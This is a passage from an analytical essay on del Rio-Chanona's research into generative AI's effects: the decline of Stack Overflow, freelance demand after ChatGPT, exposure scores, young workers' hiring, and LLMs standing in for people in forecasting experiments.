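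ChatGPT replaced easy questions first, which fits Xue's account better. But the number of questions on the site fell by about 95% over those three years. If Python followed the rest of the site, the number of advanced Python questions fell too, by roughly four-fifths, and del Rio-Chanona's team were right that the forum was losing more than beginners' questions.

It is less clear who left. In the *PNAS Nexus* study, posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, those by users with more than 100 earlier posts by about 15%, and those by everyone in between by a little over 20%. Xue and colleagues find the strongest effects among inexperienced users and a significant fall in new sign-ups. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's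 *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). These researchers used different definitions and periods, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. A forum needs both newcomers, who replace the people who leave, and experts, who write many of the answers.

### The digital public goods argument

Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors describe Stack Overflow as a digital public good, an online resource that anyone can use without using it up. They argue that when a programmer asks about an error message there, the question, the answers and any corrections stay online for the next person. If the programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the exchange stays in a private chat and the archive doesn't grow.

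AI companies train models such as ChatGPT on archives like Stack Overflow's. If ChatGPT leads people to stop adding to these archives, future models will have less human writing to learn from, particularly about new software. The companies could use text written by other models instead, but del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors cite experiments in which this made the new models worse. They compare it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

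OpenAI keeps users' chats with ChatGPT and can learn from what people ask and how they react to the answers. A new competitor has no such records, and the public archive it would otherwise rely on is going out of date. Del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors therefore expect an early lead to grow until users and programmers find it hard to switch to another product.

They also suggest that the decline of Stack Overflow could make it harder to match programmers with jobs, because programmers use their record on the forum to show employers what they can do. They add that if ChatGPT helps most with popular programming languages, people have less reason to try a new one.

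The team measured the fall in posts and used a 2023 survey of 89,184 developers to check whether ChatGPT users wrote less on the forum. Users of ChatGPT were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers, a small difference that doesn't prove cause and effect. The team did not see anyone's chats, and it did not train or test a language model. Its claims about training data and competition are predictions that rely on other people's research.

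### Stack Overflow since 2023

Del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors noted in the final version of their paper that posting was still falling in spring 2024, though more slowly. It then fell much faster. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the yearly totals from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
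| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026 (January to July) | 12,322 |

The number of questions fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Cornelißen reports that programmers asked fewer than 1,000 questions in September 2026. The monthly figures vary slightly depending on when someone queries the database, because it omits deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real decline is probably steeper.

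The timing of the later collapse fits the spread of AI. In Stack Overflow's surveys, 44% of developers said they used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But researchers can't measure how much of the collapse is due to LLMs simply by extending the original analysis. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors explain that their four comparison sites no longer work as a comparison because good models became available in Russia and China and models got much better at mathematics.

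Stack Overflow disputes that the forum's knowledge is disappearing. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community said that 64% of developers in its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that AI companies still use the forum's content to train and improve their models. Stack Overflow sells that content, so it has an interest in making this claim. The statement also concerns the existing archive, whereas the worry in the *PNAS Nexus* paper was about what people would no longer add.

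### Whether models have run short of data

LLMs have so far kept improving despite the shortage. Han and colleagues mention LLMs' progress in competitive programming and olympiad mathematics, and programmers would hardly have abandoned the forum if the answers they got elsewhere were getting worse. So the strong prediction, that losing such forums would soon hold models back, looks wrong.

A narrower version of the claim could still be right. Models might be even better if people had kept posting, and the difference would most likely show with new programming tools, which the old archive doesn't cover. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn enough about these tools from documentation and code. Han and colleagues don't answer it, because they studied which questions people stopped asking rather than how models performed afterwards. They did find that people still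 ask about some new subjects on the forum. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold, but only to 0.15% of the total.

The prediction about competition has fared worse in its original form. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors expected OpenAI's early lead to grow, but they mention in the same article that many models as good as ChatGPT or better had already appeared, including open-source ones. Private chats evidently did not give OpenAI a decisive lead, though they may still favour the few companies with many users over new entrants.

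## Research at UCL on generative AI and work

Nobody loses a paid job when a programmer asks ChatGPT a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona next asked whether employers also use ChatGPT for work they used to pay people to do. She looked first at a freelancing website, where clients can stop hiring within days.

### Freelance work after ChatGPT

In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler et al., 2025), del Rio-Chanona and five co-authors studied more than three million job posts on a large freelancing platform that wished to remain anonymous. The posts run from January 2021 to September 2023, about ten months after ChatGPT's release.

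Clients on the platform tag each post with the skills they want. The researchers grouped posts by the meaning of their tags rather than counting the tags, because the platform keeps renaming them ("news writing style" became "news writing"). They turned each post's tags into a phrase beginning "Expert in" and used a language model to convert the phrase into 384 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering program can group the posts. It found 286 clusters, which the researchers merged into 116.

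They then sorted the clusters by what an LLM could do when ChatGPT came out. Skills are substitutable if a non-expert with an LLM can do the work about as well as an expert. They are complementary if the work still needs an expert, but an LLM at least halves the time it takes. The team called the remaining clusters unaffected.

Two of the researchers labelled the original clusters by hand and picked 55 whose labels they were confident in. They used these to refine their instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which then labelled all 286. Its labels matched theirs on 93% of the 55, but it was probably less accurate on the rest, since the researchers had chosen clear cases and adjusted the instructions to fit them. The researchers reviewed every label and changed those they disagreed with. In the end, 12 clusters were substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

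Using difference-in-differences, the team estimated that demand for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to the unaffected clusters. Demand for unaffected skills rose by 17% over the same period, so the absolute fall was smaller. The team added the two percentages to get a fall of 7%, but multiplying the two changes (1.17 × 0.76) gives a fall of about 11%.

| Skill cluster | Label | Change relative to unaffected skills |
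|---|---|---|
| "About us" pages | Substitutable | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | Substitutable | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | Substitutable | −23% |
| Writing for blogs | Substitutable | −20% |
| Machine learning | Complementary | +24% |
| AI-powered chatbots | Complementary | +179% |

The abstract puts the falls in writing and translation at 20–50%. It gives 24% for machine learning, but the results section gives 29%. Estimates for single clusters are less reliable than the average, because demand for some skills was already rising or falling before ChatGPT.

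Demand for complementary skills as a group did not change significantly, but it fell for some of them, including JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which were also among the hardest-hit languages on Stack Overflow. Among substitutable skills, demand fell mainly for jobs of up to three weeks. Applicants per substitutable post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work, roughly as one would expect if the same people were competing for fewer jobs. The budgets clients offered did not change significantly, but the team had no data on what freelancers earned.

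By the team's estimates, posts seeking inexperienced workers grew by about 14% in complementary clusters. Such posts rose by about a third in unaffected clusters, so demand for novices in complementary work fell by about 15% relative to those clusters. Novices missed out on growth that they would probably have had otherwise.

Two checks support the conclusion that ChatGPT caused the shift. The team found no effect when they pretended that ChatGPT had come out in May 2022. They also shuffled the labels among the clusters many times and confirmed that the result was unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 12 substitutable clusters. Hindsight may still have influenced the labels, because the researchers assigned them in 2024, after several studies had reported falling demand for writing and translation.

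### What one platform can show about ordinary jobs

Teutloff and colleagues expect traditional labour markets to follow similar patterns, but more slowly, because employers there must deal with contracts and severance rules. This is plausible for some kinds of work, but there are two reasons not to apply the 24% figure to employees.

A client who stops hiring freelancers may be giving the work to its own staff. If a marketing assistant uses ChatGPT to write the "about us" page, a freelancer loses work but the assistant stays employed. The researchers use this to explain why demand for novice freelancers was weak even though experiments find that AI helps inexperienced people most. Firms' own junior staff may have become productive enough to do without outside help. The team couldn't test this because they did not see what happened inside the firms.

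A short freelance job often consists of a single task, while an employee does many. A company can stop paying for blog posts and still need the person who also plans the campaign and talks to customers. The freelancers are also unusual in that many live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe. The study is therefore strong evidence that clients stopped paying for certain tasks, but much weaker evidence about how many employees will lose their jobs.

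### Exposure scores and their limits

GPT-4o's labels are a simple measure of AI exposure, meaning how far AI could technically do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Researchers have produced many such measures, and *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares them. Del Rio-Chanona wrote this review with Teutloff and three researchers at the International Labour Organization.

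Most of the scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Frey and Osborne's scores, which del Rio-Chanona had used in her automation model, are based on experts' opinions. Webb looked for tasks whose descriptions resembled the wording of AI patents. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it could do each task at least as well as a person in half the time. Researchers who score tasks then combine the task scores into one score for the whole occupation.

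Who seems to be at risk depends largely on the choice of score. Frey and Osborne's scores correlate negatively with wages (−0.56), so low-paid jobs look most exposed. Eloundou's scores and those of Felten and colleagues correlate positively with wages (+0.42 and +0.54), so higher-paid jobs look more exposed. This difference further weakens del Rio-Chanona's finding of a "double hit" to low-wage workers, at least as a description of generative AI, because it was based on Frey and Osborne's scores.

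Exposure also differs by country and sex. According to the ILO estimates in the review, 5.5% of jobs in rich countries have high potential for substitution, compared with 0.4% in poor ones. Within rich countries, the share is 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men. When the team mapped average exposure scores onto a network of similar occupations, management, office support and business jobs were both highly exposed and central, meaning that people in them have many other jobs they could move to. But if the central occupations shrink together, workers elsewhere may lose their usual routes to better jobs.

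Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise the whole approach. The scores don't include wages, prices or the cost of installing the technology, so they don't show how likely firms are to adopt it. Del Rio-Chanona had made much the same point about robot waiters in 2019. The scores are also based on today's tasks, but a firm that adopts AI may reorganise the work and eliminate some of them. Researchers also disagree about what a high score means for a worker, who might lose the job, need retraining or become more productive.

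They add that when researchers use an LLM to produce exposure scores, the scores may just reflect popular opinion in its training data. The same objection applies to the labels in the freelance study, but people checked those labels, and demand for the substitutable skills fell afterwards. Most exposure scores have not had such a direct test.

### Simple tasks, complex tasks and productivity

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure what happens when people use AI. In the review, the team reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, where researchers randomly give some participants access to AI and compare them with the rest. In field experiments in real workplaces, the gains are 15–30%.

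To see where the gains come from, the team classified the tasks in these experiments by four questions:

- Does the task need specialised knowledge that an AI model is unlikely to have picked up in training?
- Is the goal ambiguous, or success a matter of opinion?
- Do the parts depend on one another, so that one failure ruins the whole?
- Does it need a lot of context, such as special tools or experience of a particular company?

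The team classified a task as complex if the answer to at least three of the questions was yes, and as simple otherwise. Drafting a generic email, for example, is simple. Programming can be either, so the team judged the specific task in each experiment rather than the profession.

More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. In one by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and got better grades, and the weaker writers gained most. But most of the ChatGPT group submitted the chatbot's text with little or no editing. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors call this "passive pasting". They point out that the weaker writers may not have become better at writing, and that an employer who notices the pasting might automate the task.

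AI did not always help. Korean students who used ChatGPT did worse at mathematics, and the weakest students suffered most because they couldn't spot its mistakes. In another experiment, radiologists used an AI system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but their diagnoses did not improve overall. They took longer and combined its advice badly with their own judgement.

The 20–60% range therefore describes mostly short, well-defined tasks and shouldn't be applied to whole jobs. It is also dated, because most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or tools built on similar models, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Those early failures at mathematics, in particular, are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

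### Young workers

In the review's summary, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that American companies that adopted AI reduced hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. But the 13% appears to come from an early version of a Stanford study, which instead measured the relative fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, whether or not their own employer had adopted it.

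The Stanford researchers have since updated their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

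Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The difference among young people comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers identified those occupations from records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. These records partly address the review's criticism of exposure scores because they show actual use, but they don't show which employers have adopted AI.

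Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Part of it began before ChatGPT. They find no sign of economy-wide job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

British data show a similar pattern, which is difficult to explain for the same reason. *Canaries in the column?*, a post by Schlicht on the Bank of England's staff blog, compares AI exposure with online job adverts in 26 groups of occupations and finds a strong correlation of −0.70. Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Customer service adverts fell by 23%.

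Schlicht doubts that AI explains the decline. British firms had hired too many people after the pandemic, and then faced higher minimum wages and payroll taxes. The most exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, had also moved furthest towards remote work. Training juniors remotely is more expensive, so firms might have hired fewer of them even without AI.

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because it would also hurt young people most. But the Stanford gap persists when the researchers account for remote work, and it has kept widening years after most offices settled into their new arrangements. Schlicht's data can't show which explanation is right, because they cover vacancies for people of all ages. AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young Americans, but how large a part is unclear, and the Danish result is a reason not to assume that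 other countries will see the same fall.

### LLMs as stand-ins for people

Del Rio-Chanona has also tried using LLMs in economic modelling. If an LLM reacted to prices or job offers as people do, an agent-based modeller could put it in a simulation instead of inventing a rule for how people behave.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) investigated this question by repeating a laboratory experiment from 2009. Six participants forecast the price of a good in each of 50 rounds and earn more the more accurate their forecasts are. They never see one another's forecasts, but the average forecast determines the actual price, apart from a little random noise.

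In one version, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy shares because they expect them to go up:

*p* = (20/21) × (*p̄* + 3)

In the other, high forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a good price grow too much:

*p* = (20/21) × (123 − *p̄*)

Economists call these positive and negative feedback. In both markets the equilibrium price is 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. When people make the same error in the first market, their forecasts are still close to the actual price, so they have little reason to correct them.

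In March and April 2024, the team gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same instructions that the human participants received. They varied the randomness of the answers and how many of its own earlier responses each agent could see. All the agents saw the full price history.

With negative feedback, people usually reached the equilibrium within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25. With positive feedback, people's prices swung widely and sometimes never settled. GPT-3.5 produced a slow bubble, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. Like people, both models followed trends in the positive-feedback market but not in the negative-feedback one. GPT-4 needed to see at least three of its earlier responses, and with only one it never converged in either market.

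The way GPT-3.5's bubble burst shows how superficial the resemblance can be. In round 39, one agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its last one. This random slip stopped the rise, and the other agents gradually followed the price down. The market turned as human markets do, but not because any agent had decided the price was too high.

The LLMs also varied less than people. Human participants in the positive market fell into two groups, one of which started from the last price and added the recent trend, while the other adjusted its earlier forecasts more gradually. The LLMs had no equivalent of the first group. In the negative market, people used many different strategies, but the LLMs nearly all expected the last price to continue. (In their discussion, the researchers instead call the LLMs less naive than people there, which contradicts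 their own results.)

This is a serious problem for agent-based models, which are meant to include different kinds of people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest giving the agents different ages, political views or attitudes to risk. They also chose the settings for their detailed comparison because these seemed to match people best, so LLMs have not solved the problem of free parameters. The contrast between the two markets still appeared under most of the other settings. Newer models might do better or worse, since a more capable model could come closer to the rational forecast of 60 and so behave less like a person.

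### Resilience as well as efficiency

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss how to judge a labour market in *Beyond Efficiency*, a chapter in the 2026 Santa Fe volume. They argue that labour economists have traditionally emphasised efficiency, roughly how well a market matches people to jobs. They want researchers to also study resilience, or how well a market copes with disruptions such as AI and the move to green energy.

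Suppose nearly everyone in a town works at one very productive call centre. The town's labour market is efficient while the call centre stays open, but if AI takes over the calls, hundreds of people with the same skills will be looking for work at once. A town with more varied employers might produce less in a normal year but recover faster. Two of the chapter's co-authors had already explored this idea for American cities. In *Universal resilience patterns in labor markets*, Moro, Frank and colleagues (2021) borrowed from ecology to model a city's resilience based on how similar its jobs' required skills are.

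The chapter's main policy proposal is to simulate measures before introducing them. A government could use a model like the occupational mobility network to compare retraining schemes by how many people they keep out of long-term unemployment while jobs are changing. Del Rio-Chanona described a similar aim for the whole volume in SFI Press' *New Book* (2026), saying that shocks spread quickly and that she and her fellow editors want to "give policymakers tools that reflect that reality".

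Her views on AI and jobs since ChatGPT appear mainly in co-written work, and they are cautious. She and her co-authors do not predict mass unemployment. *AI and jobs* notes that similar fears in the 2010s had not come true, and that the net effect is hard to estimate because few researchers study the jobs AI might create. In the freelance study, she and her colleagues call for retraining and for employers to help people use LLMs to complement their skills. They recommend foundational skills and analytical thinking, much as she did in 2019. That advice now looks less safe, since some newer exposure scores rank actuaries and budget analysts among the most exposed occupations.

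The strongest objection to *Beyond Efficiency* is that resilience may not be a separate goal. If a shock leaves people unemployed for years, the economy loses the work they would have done, and an economist can count that loss as inefficiency. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors describe unemployment and the costs of changing jobs as welfare losses that could change which policy is best. If the objection is right, economists need better models of the transition, but they don't need resilience as a second standard alongside efficiency.

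This is largely true by definition, but many standard models compare the economy before and after a shock and leave out the years between, so a separate measure of resilience would at least make economists look at those years. The harder problem is whether the simulations are good enough to guide policy. General training costs money and a more varied local economy may be less productive, so a government would need to know how much protection it would get in return. The 2021 automation model can't yet provide such numbers, since its results for single occupations are only illustrations.
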